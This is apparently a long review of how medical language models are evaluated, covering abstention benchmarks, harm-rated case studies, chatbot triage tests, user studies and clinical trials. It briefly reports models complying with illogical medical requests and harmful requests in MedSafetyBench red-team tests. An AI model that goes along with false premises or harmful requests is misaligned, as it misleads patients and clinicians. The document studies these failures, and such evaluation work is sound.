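CLEAR also never offered "None of the above" together with the right answer, so it couldn't detect excessive caution. Llama 3.1 8B chose "None of the above" on 78% of MedQA questions where it was the right answer alongside three wrong options, but answered only 62% of the normal questions correctly. The model may have recognised the wrong answers or simply favoured "None of the above".

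Tahermazandarani and colleagues' experiment has a similar weakness. They replaced the right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which GPT-4o chose 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%. But the questions still contained all their original information, so a model that could work out the original answer had some reason to reject the statement. GPT-5's average confidence dropped from 81% on the normal questions to 69% on the altered ones, while GPT-4o's fell only from 91% to 86%. As a result, GPT-5 made confident errors on 19% of the questions and GPT-4o on 43%. GPT-5 was worse at abstaining but better at signalling doubt, so which model is safer depends on whether the user sees the confidence score.

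Some software also forces the model to choose from fixed options, such as an app that must send every patient to a department on a list or a program that must attach a code to every diagnosis. For such products, CLEAR is a good reason to include an option to choose none of the listed answers and to test its exact wording. It is weaker evidence about a chatbot that can answer in its own words.

### Do prompts and newer models change the result?

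Guo and colleagues report that the overall pattern held when they varied the instructions in preliminary tests, and they regard the deficit as a built-in bias. Asking for a chain of thought raised abstention by only 2 to 9 points on average, depending on the benchmark.

Results on MetaMedQA suggest that instructions can matter much more. This benchmark offers "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer" with every question, so it can measure both too little and too much caution. Of its 1,373 questions, 1,096 have an ordinary right answer, while "None of the above" is right for 115 and "I don't know" for 162. The last group includes 100 questions about an organ that doesn't exist and others with essential parts missing.

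| Model | Prompt | "I don't know" chosen when right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No warning | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o | Warning that some questions might have no answer | 44% to 52% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Also asked whether more information was needed | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Also asked whether more information was needed | 56.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | No warning | 8.6% |

A warning made GPT-4o more than ten times as likely to choose "I don't know" when it should. Without a warning, the much newer and more capable GPT-6 Sol did little better than GPT-4o. With the same prompt, GPT-5.5 did about twice as well as the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano. These results suggest that capability helps a model recognise unanswerable questions, but mainly when the prompt makes clear that some questions are unanswerable.

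The extra caution seems to have lowered accuracy on ordinary questions only slightly. GPT-5.5's overall score implies that it still got about 91% of them right, compared with 94.6% for GPT-6 Sol, and part of that difference may be due to the models themselves rather than the caution.

GPT-6 Sol chose "None of the above" in 73.9% of the cases where that was the correct answer, 21 percentage points below its accuracy on ordinary questions. A gap like the one in CLEAR therefore remained in a model released since, and reasoning did not remove it.

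MetaMedQA marks "None of the above" as wrong on questions about an imaginary organ, although it is a sensible reply. Jev chose it for 38 of the 100 such questions and "I don't know" for only 10, so its official score understates its caution. Even so, it chose an invented fact for the other 52. Overall accuracy also hides such errors. Warner and colleagues, who use MetaMedQA as one of their benchmarks, score it by accuracy alone. By that measure, GPT-6 Sol gets a respectable 82.7%.

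### Noticing that information is missing

In a clinic, the more common problem is a real question with some facts missing. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tried to imitate this by adding warnings to complete questions. The mildest warning was that some clinical details might be incomplete, and the strongest was an instruction to answer cautiously if uncertain. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%, and no model's average confidence fell by more than about four points.

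The researchers see this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but the warnings removed no information from the questions, so staying about equally confident was the correct behavior. The result is reassuring as a test of whether confidence stays stable when a question is reworded. Testing whether a model detects missing information would require removing an important fact.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) compares cases with clear, moderate and missing evidence. Model confidence was highest when the evidence was clear and lowest when it was both missing and ambiguous. Confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of about 0.87. These results contradict the view that models' confidence is unaffected by missing information.

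However, missing information lowered confidence by only about 5 points on average. Presenting the answer options by name lowered it by about 3 points, even though the evidence was the same. A computer can use differences that small to rank thousands of cases, but a doctor who sees 85% instead of 90% is unlikely to realise that a test result is missing. It would be safer for the model to request the missing fact, but a multiple-choice test can't measure whether it does.

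### Illogical requests

A model can also fail by accepting a false assumption in the user's request. Guo and colleagues cite experiments by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which language models tended to comply with illogical medical requests, such as requests that presented a brand-name medicine and its generic version as different drugs. The models often gave confident justifications for the false assumption.

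For example, a user might ask a model for a note telling patients to stop taking Tylenol and switch to acetaminophen because it is safer. The model should point out that Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen. A model that writes the note anyway would probably still give the right answer if asked directly what Tylenol contains.

This resembles the problem in CLEAR, where models chose from a list even when every answer on it was wrong. In both cases, the model answers the request as given when it should point out what is wrong with it. Both failures could come from training models to be helpful or from a lack of knowledge, and a more knowledgeable model would be safer only if lack of knowledge is the cause.

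A hospital can check whether a model lacks a piece of knowledge or has it but doesn't use it. It would first ask the model whether two names refer to the same medicine, then, in a separate conversation, make a request that assumes they refer to different ones. A model that answers the question incorrectly and complies with the request lacks the knowledge, while one that answers correctly but still complies has the knowledge and doesn't use it. A higher exam score would not distinguish between these failures.

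## How safe are the answers in realistic cases?

People who ask a chatbot for medical advice usually describe a problem and expect a plan. Everything in the reply can be true, but it can still omit a test the patient needed. Newer evaluations therefore have models write free-text answers to realistic cases, and some evaluations also rate how much harm each mistake could do.

### Rubrics in place of answer keys

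HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, consists mostly of conversations between a chatbot and a member of the public. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric that lists what a good answer should or should not contain and assigns positive or negative points to each item. A model grades each answer against the rubric, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

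Suppose a parent asks whether a two-month-old baby should drink water in hot weather. A rubric might give 8 points for advising against water, 5 for listing the signs of dehydration that require seeing a doctor, and −9 for recommending water. An answer that advises against water but doesn't list the signs earns 8 of 13 possible points, or 62%.

HealthBench can also measure worst-case performance by taking the lowest score among k answers to each conversation. If a model's answer scores 80% nine times out of ten and 20% the tenth time, its average is 74%, but its expected worst score is 59% with four answers and 31% with 16. The average describes a typical user's experience, but a company with millions of users should expect some of them to get answers closer to the worst score.

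MedHELM, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2026, covers a wider range of work, with tasks in five areas: clinical decisions, writing notes, communicating with patients, helping with research, and administration. Much of its data is private, which protects patients and limits contamination, but Warner and colleagues point out that outsiders can't replicate most of it.

Models rank differently on open-ended tasks than on exams. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first in Warner and colleagues' tests with fixed answers but eighth of 12 models on their open-ended tests, which include HealthBench. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 came first and second on the open-ended tests. The hard part of HealthBench was about as difficult for the models as MedXpertQA, where the average score was about 24%.

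The choice of judge may partly explain OpenAI's lead, since Warner and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, another OpenAI model, to mark nearly all the open-ended tests. Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, quotes a critic who says that model judges "tend to reward family resemblance". The critic works for the company that owns UpToDate, a competing product, but the concern is reasonable.

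### How NOHARM defines harm

A rubric score counts trivial and dangerous mistakes together. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) separated them by having specialists rate the possible harm of a model recommending or omitting each action. They most recently revised the study in July 2026.

The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. Physicians chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered details so that nobody could identify the patients. A language model then generated 20 variations of each case, and specialists picked ten of the 20 that should not change their advice. With the original cases, this makes 1,100 versions.

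To list the possible actions, the team collected suggestions from eight language models and merged the duplicates, leaving 4,249 actions. A panel of 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists, rated the actions from 1 to 9, with three physicians per action. A rating of 7 or above means that a doctor should take the action and omitting it counts as harmful, while recommending an action rated 3 or below counts as harmful. A rating of 1 or 9 means that the wrong choice could cause severe harm, which under the World Health Organization's definitions includes a shortened life, major lasting injury or the need for a life-saving intervention. If the three physicians did not all agree that the harm was severe, the team downgraded it to moderate.

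In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. She wants to continue, and her next dose is due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling that dose, calling her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive medicines, even though it had the best overall safety score in an earlier version of the study.

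A model judge matches each answer to the list of actions. The judge agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.80 against 0.78). Deciding how safe a reply is is harder than checking whether it mentions a blood test, and model judges are much less dependable when they have to give an overall mark. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which scores medical answers with a panel of models, cites a study in which different judges' absolute scores showed almost no agreement.

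NOHARM scores only the recommendations that match an action on its list, so a model's score would not drop if it gave dangerous advice that none of the eight models had suggested.

### The best and worst results

The July 2026 version covers general models and four clinical tools, which search medical literature or guidelines before answering. Palmer reports the rates for both groups, and AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) gives the rate for a baseline that recommends no action.

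| System | Cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|
| Four clinical tools | 2.9% to 5.4% |
| General models | 8.9% to 24.6% |
| Recommending nothing | 37% |

AMBOSS says that its tool, LiSA, had the lowest rate. Other companies drew different conclusions. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Doximity's tool performed best and that the head of OpenEvidence, a competitor, objected to a repeat test. The differences among the four clinical tools were not statistically significant, so there is little basis for ranking them.

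A model that fails one version of a case tends to fail the others, so the 1,100 versions provide less evidence than 1,100 unrelated cases would. Wu and colleagues report correlations of 0.5 to 0.85 between results on the same case. By the usual formula for clustered data, 1,100/(1 + 10 × correlation), the versions are equivalent to only about 116 to 183 unrelated cases. In a sample of that size, the gap between 2.9% and 5.4% is a difference of a few cases.

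The gap between clinical tools and general models is larger, but in other tests the general models did better. Palmer describes a study from NYU Langone Health, published in June 2026, in which models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate's tool on exam questions, HealthBench conversations and 100 questions from the hospital's doctors (though OpenEvidence tied with Google's AI search results on the doctors' questions). In another study, which used more than 600 questions supplied by OpenEvidence, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers. Those questions were far longer than the NYU doctors' questions, which tended to be short. A hospital choosing between products would learn more from testing them on its own doctors' questions than from any of these rankings.

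General ability predicted safety only moderately. In the earlier version, which tested 31 models, safety correlated at 0.61 with a test of graduate-level science and at 0.64 with a ranking based on users' preferences, each accounting for about 40% of the variation in safety. Safety had no significant correlation with MedQA scores, and neither a model's size nor its training to reason predicted it. Larger models and reasoning models were better only at avoiding actions of doubtful value. The result doesn't support the idea that advice automatically becomes safer with scale, though it doesn't rule out an effect of size within one family, because the models came from many developers.

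### Omissions and wrong actions

In the same earlier version, 76.6% of severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. Omissions made up 50.2% of harmful errors of all severities, although Lazarus gives the 76.6% figure for that whole group.

Omissions made up 76.6% of the models' severe errors, but they would also make up 63.9% of the severe errors of a program that picked actions from the list at random, because the cases contain many essential actions to miss. The models do tend to omit things, then, but less than the headline figure suggests. The judge also often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told.

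Lazarus quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol, who co-chairs Doximity's review programme, as saying that omissions should be "as close to zero as possible". A model can avoid omissions by recommending everything, but unnecessary tests can also harm people, through complications or false alarms that lead to further procedures. Across 176 models and combinations of models, those that covered more of the essential actions also recommended more doubtful ones (a correlation of −0.69 between completeness and restraint). Safety was highest at a moderate level of restraint.

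Having a second model review the first one's answer reduced harm in some arrangements. In the July 2026 version, the gain depended on a strong model doing the final review, and teams of models from different companies did better than a model that reviewed its own work. This fits the earlier finding that running one model repeatedly can't expose the errors it makes every time.

### Potential harm and injured patients

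Nobody acted on the advice in NOHARM, so its percentages are not rates of injury, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world clinical event rates. A bad answer injures a patient only if somebody follows it without noticing the problem and the harm then occurs.

If 5% of a tool's answers could cause severe harm, doctors catch three-quarters of these, and one in ten of the rest injures someone, then about 1 in 800 consultations leads to an injury (0.05 × 0.25 × 0.1). The catch rate and the injury rate matter most, but both are invented here. The catch rate could be much lower for a person at home with no doctor to check the answer.

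Every model had less potential for harm than recommending nothing, which is a good reason not to dismiss the technology where specialists are scarce. But this baseline is also limited, because a doctor who can't reach a specialist would normally order some tests and prescribe something. The relevant comparison is with the doctor's own plan.

Studies of tools in actual use have so far found little harm to patients. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from October 2026, found under-triage rates (how often a tool advised less urgent care than the patient needed) of 2% to 17.2%. None of the studies it reviewed attributed a serious adverse event to the AI. In one study, 53% of the patients the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours, so the care patients get can differ greatly from the tool's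 advice.

This is mildly reassuring, but the studies were small. The 17.2% comes from 877 assessments. If a tool seriously injured one user in 1,000, a study of that size would have a 42% chance (0.999⁸⁷⁷) of including no such injury.

### Models compared with physicians

Doctors also leave things out, and the earlier version of NOHARM measured how often. Ten internal medicine physicians answered 30 of the cases with the internet and medical references but no AI. The best model's safety score was 9.7 points higher than theirs, and the weakest model's was 19.2 points lower. The average model also covered the essential actions more completely than the physicians did. But the physicians were generalists answering questions that other generalists had thought difficult enough to send to a specialist. We can therefore infer little from the comparison about how the models would do against a cardiologist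 on a heart problem.

A better-known comparison, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Science* on 30 April 2026. It reports six experiments, most of them with OpenAI's o1-preview. The preprint dates from December 2024 and was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*; "superhuman" was dropped from the published title. When the journal published the results, the model was at least 16 months old and OpenAI had already replaced it.

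The experiment closest to practice used the records of 76 patients from an emergency department in Boston. The o1 model and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay. Two other physicians graded the lists without being told who had written them, and they could rarely tell. The table shows how often a list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

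| Point in the stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest on arrival, when the least information was available. At that point it led the better physician by nine patients. This is the strongest part of the study because it used real records that nobody had tidied up for an exam.

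The other experiments used published or specially written cases. On 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview included the right diagnosis in its list 78.3% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. Its results were similar on cases published after its training data ended, which is evidence against memorization. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, its median score was 89%. Physicians scored 34% with ordinary resources and 41% with GPT-4's help.

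According to the abstract, o1-preview outperformed physicians in all experiments, but some of the differences were not statistically significant. On six diagnostic cases, the model had a median score of 97% and physicians with ordinary resources had 74%, but with so few cases, chance could explain the gap. The model was also not significantly better at listing the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions a doctor must rule out first. For safety, that result matters more than the average quality of the model's list of diagnoses.

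Brodeur and colleagues caution that they tested only text, whereas a doctor also sees how ill a patient looks. They ask for trials with patients and call the emergency experiment a proof of concept because emergency doctors mainly have to decide who needs treatment at once and who can go home. TechTarget's *AI outperforms docs on clinical reasoning, but not ready for solo work* quotes Brodeur's warning that a model might name the right disease and "also suggest unnecessary testing that could expose a patient to harm", which the grading of the emergency cases would not have detected.

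### Consumer chatbots and emergencies

When members of the public ask a chatbot about their health, no clinician checks the answer. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, cites OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. It also describes a test of four chatbots in which some answers recommended water for infants, left out emergency precautions after a miscarriage, or assumed that heartburn was harmless without asking about the patient's history.

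OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and one that added test results and examination findings. They then varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms. This produced 960 responses, half of them to cases with a single correct level of urgency.

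| Correct advice | Responses | ChatGPT Health correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% |

News coverage of this test focused on the last row, where the chatbot told patients in 33 of 64 emergency responses that they could wait a day or two. But those 64 responses came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and the asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Combining all six scenarios lowers the error rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is the error rate for emergencies in general, because measuring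 that would require many more scenarios in realistic proportions.

The asthma failure is still serious because it was consistent and the model's output included the warning sign. The patient's carbon dioxide was rising, an early sign of failing breathing, but the model's explanation was that this did not prove immediate danger. Adding test results raised accuracy across all urgency levels from 54.6% to 77.9%, but did not reduce under-triage of the emergencies, which went from 15 of 32 responses to 18 of 32, a difference that could be due to chance.

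Ramaswamy and colleagues also checked when the product showed a banner with a crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 responses to the case without laboratory results and in none of the 16 responses to the case with normal results. This is the most troubling result in the study, because normal blood tests have no bearing on suicide risk and neither users nor doctors could have predicted that they would affect the banner.

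The test had limits that probably affected the scores. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels, so it could not advise waiting unless a particular symptom got worse. The results also describe the product as it was in early 2026.

Later tests of general chatbots found lower rates of under-triage, but they used different questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, from November 2026, used questions about breathing problems and collected 150 responses from each model.

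| Model | Under-triage, all questions | Under-triage, high-risk questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% |

*Large language models for late-life depression*, from September 2026, tested chatbots on questions about depression in older people. It found under-triage in 10% of ChatGPT's responses, 15.6% of Gemini's and 22.2% of those from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. In cases that called for a crisis response, only 12 of ChatGPT's 30 answers gave a complete one, and the other two chatbots did worse.

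Broader ratings give similar figures but are harder to interpret. In *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, Houston (2026) reports a test in which a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". *No-Harm-Jury* cites an evaluation in which physicians rated 5% to 13% of chatbots' replies to real patients' questions as unsafe. These two results need not conflict, because a misleading or badly incomplete answer can be highly problematic without putting anyone in danger.

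### Why an average can hide a missed emergency

Emergencies made up 13% of the responses with one correct answer in Ramaswamy and colleagues' test. They probably make up a much smaller share of the questions people ask chatbots day to day, so they would affect an average over those questions less.

Suppose one question in 100 is an emergency, and a chatbot handles half of the emergencies and 95% of everything else correctly. Its overall accuracy is 94.6%. An update then raises its accuracy on ordinary questions to 96% but makes it miss every emergency. Overall accuracy rises to 95.0%, so a developer who looked only at that number would release the update.

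Weighting errors by severity reduces this problem. NOHARM counts a severe error as 24 times as bad as a mild one. But Wu and colleagues chose the weights partly because they gave a stable ranking of models, and no weight is right for every user. Publishing the results for emergencies separately avoids having to choose weights, if the test includes enough emergencies.

### Changing who the patient is

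An average can also hide worse advice for one group of patients. Red-team testers, who look for inputs that make a model fail, often check for this by giving the model the same case several times and changing only the patient's sex or ethnicity. The advice should stay the same unless these details are medically relevant. *Applying Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Aerts, 2026) summarises work by Benkirane in which adding or removing such details changed the accuracy of some models. Aerts also describes MedSafetyBench, a different kind of red-team test, in which many medical models complied with harmful requests they should have refused.

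ChatGPT Health showed no significant effect of race or sex. It under-triaged Black patients in 17.0% of responses and white patients in 14.3%, but the data are compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients. In the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results, it under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients. That difference may well be chance, but a real bias could produce the same result in a sample this small. If the two groups had unrelated cases, a test would need about 2,800 responses per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 14.3% and 17.0%. Using the same cases for both groups reduces that number, but eight responses per group would still be too few.

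Comments from the patient's companions had a clearer effect. When a friend or relative played down the symptoms, ChatGPT Health changed its advice in 13.3% of borderline cases, compared with 3.3% otherwise. Nearly all the changed advice was still medically acceptable, and only about half of the changes were towards less urgent care. The comments did not significantly affect the advice in clear-cut cases. But relatives often say "it's probably nothing" in real emergencies, so a red-team test should include such a comment along with the patient's age, sex and ethnicity.

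## What happens when patients and clinicians use the models?

In most of the tests described so far, researchers gave a model the whole case and marked its answer. In practice, a patient or clinician has to describe the problem, read the reply and decide what to do. Users can lose information at each step, but they can also catch the model's mistakes. Researchers have used several study designs to answer different questions about this process.

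| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases, with people randomly assigned to a model or to other resources | Whether the model changes people's answers | Whether ill people or busy doctors would behave the same way |
| Real clinics, with a comparison of clinicians' notes or plans | Whether clinicians record and prescribe differently | Whether patients benefit |
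| Real clinics, with no comparison group | Whether the system is workable, and which problems are common | Whether care is better than it would have been |
| Real clinics, with random assignment and a count of patient outcomes | Whether patients do better | Small benefits and rare harms, unless the trial is very large |

### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people judge a medical problem at home. They registered their analysis plan in advance and recruited 1,298 UK adults, with each group chosen to resemble the national population. Participants imagined being the patient in up to two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. For each scenario, they chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance,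 and named the conditions behind their choice.

Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four others had listed the relevant conditions, and a participant's answer counted as correct if it included at least one of them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. The control group could use whatever they normally would, and mostly used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

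The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Among participants who used the same models, fewer than 34.5% named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% chose the right level of care. The control group chose the right level of care about as often but was significantly better at naming a relevant condition. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that somewhat under half of the group did so. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

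Choosing the right level of care matters more than identifying the condition, because someone who goes to hospital in time doesn't need to know the diagnosis. On that measure, the chatbots did no detectable harm, but they were no better than an ordinary search. The participants were not ill, and each received only £2.25, so they may have tried less hard than someone in pain would.

The models were also old by the time the results appeared. Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three. A newer chatbot that asks better questions might do much better with users. But the three models could already name a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, so more medical knowledge alone would not have helped much.

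### Where the information was lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the full scenario and in about 69% of conversations with participants. Only about a third of the participants' final answers included a relevant condition, so the larger drop came between the conversations and the final answers.

The first loss came partly from incomplete descriptions. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely and found that 16 participants had left important information out of their first message. Seven of them added symptoms later, unprompted or after a follow-up question from the model. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's answers could be.

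The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling the Australian emergency number, although the participants lived in the UK.

The second loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models gave an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

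Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while participants succeeded less than 20% of the time. They also used GPT-4o to simulate participants. The simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real ones, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to the real results on this measure. This weakens other research that relies on simulated patients, including the hospital referral experiments described earlier.

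### Clinicians with and without a model

Early results for doctors were disappointing, even though they should find a model easier to use because they know which facts matter and can judge a suggestion. Bean and colleagues cite a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which a language model did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In the *Science* comparison described earlier, GPT-4 gave physicians only a small gain on management cases, and they still did far worse than o1-preview working alone.

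A larger study with a 2026 model found a clearer benefit. Wu and colleagues had 101 US generalist physicians write plans for six NOHARM cases each. In an order that varied between physicians, each did two cases with conventional references and no AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked.

Physicians did better in both conditions that allowed AI, but the gains were modest, and assisted physicians still scored below leading models working alone. They often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Plans that included those actions would have outscored both the physicians and the model. Physicians who used AI exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average.

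Some physicians with access to the AI did not use it, and the benefit looked larger among those who did. This larger benefit is weaker evidence than the comparison between assigned conditions, because physicians who choose to use a model may differ in skill or effort. The scoring may also favour models, which list every step, over doctors who leave routine follow-up unstated.

Many trials with physicians are too small to detect modest gains. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a randomised trial that recruited physicians in January 2026. The trial's planners calculated that they needed 35 physicians per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 16 percentage points. By the same formula, detecting a difference of 5 points would require about 360 per group.

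### Accepting wrong advice and ignoring right advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong. The opposite failure is under-use, or ignoring a suggestion that is right. Researchers can't tell the two apart from an average score, so they have to record what each person thought before seeing the model's answer.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports on 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw the answer from a system built on Llama 4, with links to medical sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

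The table covers the decisions in which either the physician or the system, but not both, was right at first. Physicians had also judged whether at least one cited source supported the system's answer.

| | Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer despite wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |
| A source seemed to support the advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
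| No source seemed to support it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

In this experiment, physicians lost more right answers to under-use than to automation bias (61 against 17). By these counts, the system alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. If they had accepted only its right answers, they would have scored 94%.

Citations made physicians more willing to accept advice, whether or not it was correct. When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, and the apparent support was not randomized, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its source more generously. Still, hospitals should not assume that adding references will help physicians catch errors.

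All the physicians answered alone first, so part of the improvement could come from a second look at the question. Committing to an answer may also have made them more resistant to wrong advice than doctors who see the model's suggestion first.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, treat most of its patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the patient's record while the officer fills it in, but the officer makes every decision. A green sign means no concern, a yellow one offers optional advice, and a red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it before continuing.

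*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on the tool's introduction in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access. The comparison covered 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without it, and 108 physicians reviewed the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit came from. The table gives results from March onwards, after a one-month introductory period. The last two columns are calculated from the reported reductions.

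| Type of error | Relative reduction | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 31.8% | about 28% | about 19% |
| Choosing tests | 10.3% | about 35% | about 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | about 35% | about 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | about 57% | about 49% |

These reductions are useful, but Penda had to change a good deal to achieve them. Clinicians had to click a button to get advice from an earlier version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The new version ran automatically, but at first it was often too slow to influence decisions, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Officers were also getting too many red alerts, so Penda made the alerts less sensitive to gaps in the patient's history.

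Even then, officers often left the problem behind a red alert unresolved. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended this way, both among officers with the tool and in the comparison group, where the tool ran without showing anyone its alerts. From March, Penda sent experienced colleagues to coach officers and showed each officer how they compared with their peers. The share of unresolved alerts fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors had been only 4.3%, which could have been due to chance.

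The study's main weakness is that the reviewers saw only the notes. Officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes (about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study), and a fuller note can earn a better rating even if the patient received the same care. Two physicians who reviewed the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

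The benefit to patients was uncertain. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' reports can also be misleading, because those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% versus 12.3%).

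Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and none described harm caused by the tool's advice. Two patients, one from each group, died after visits in which the tool had generated red alerts that might have helped. The officer who saw the comparison-group patient could not see the alerts. The patient in the other group was an infant with low oxygen levels, seen in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen.

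### A trial that counted treatment failures

Four days after that study ended, researchers began a randomised trial of nearly the same tool in all 16 clinics. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the first trials to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

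The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the interval included 1, so the trial did not show a benefit.

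The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Even a perfect tool could have prevented only about 20 per 1,000, because most patients in primary care recover anyway. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't rule out a small one that would matter across millions of visits.

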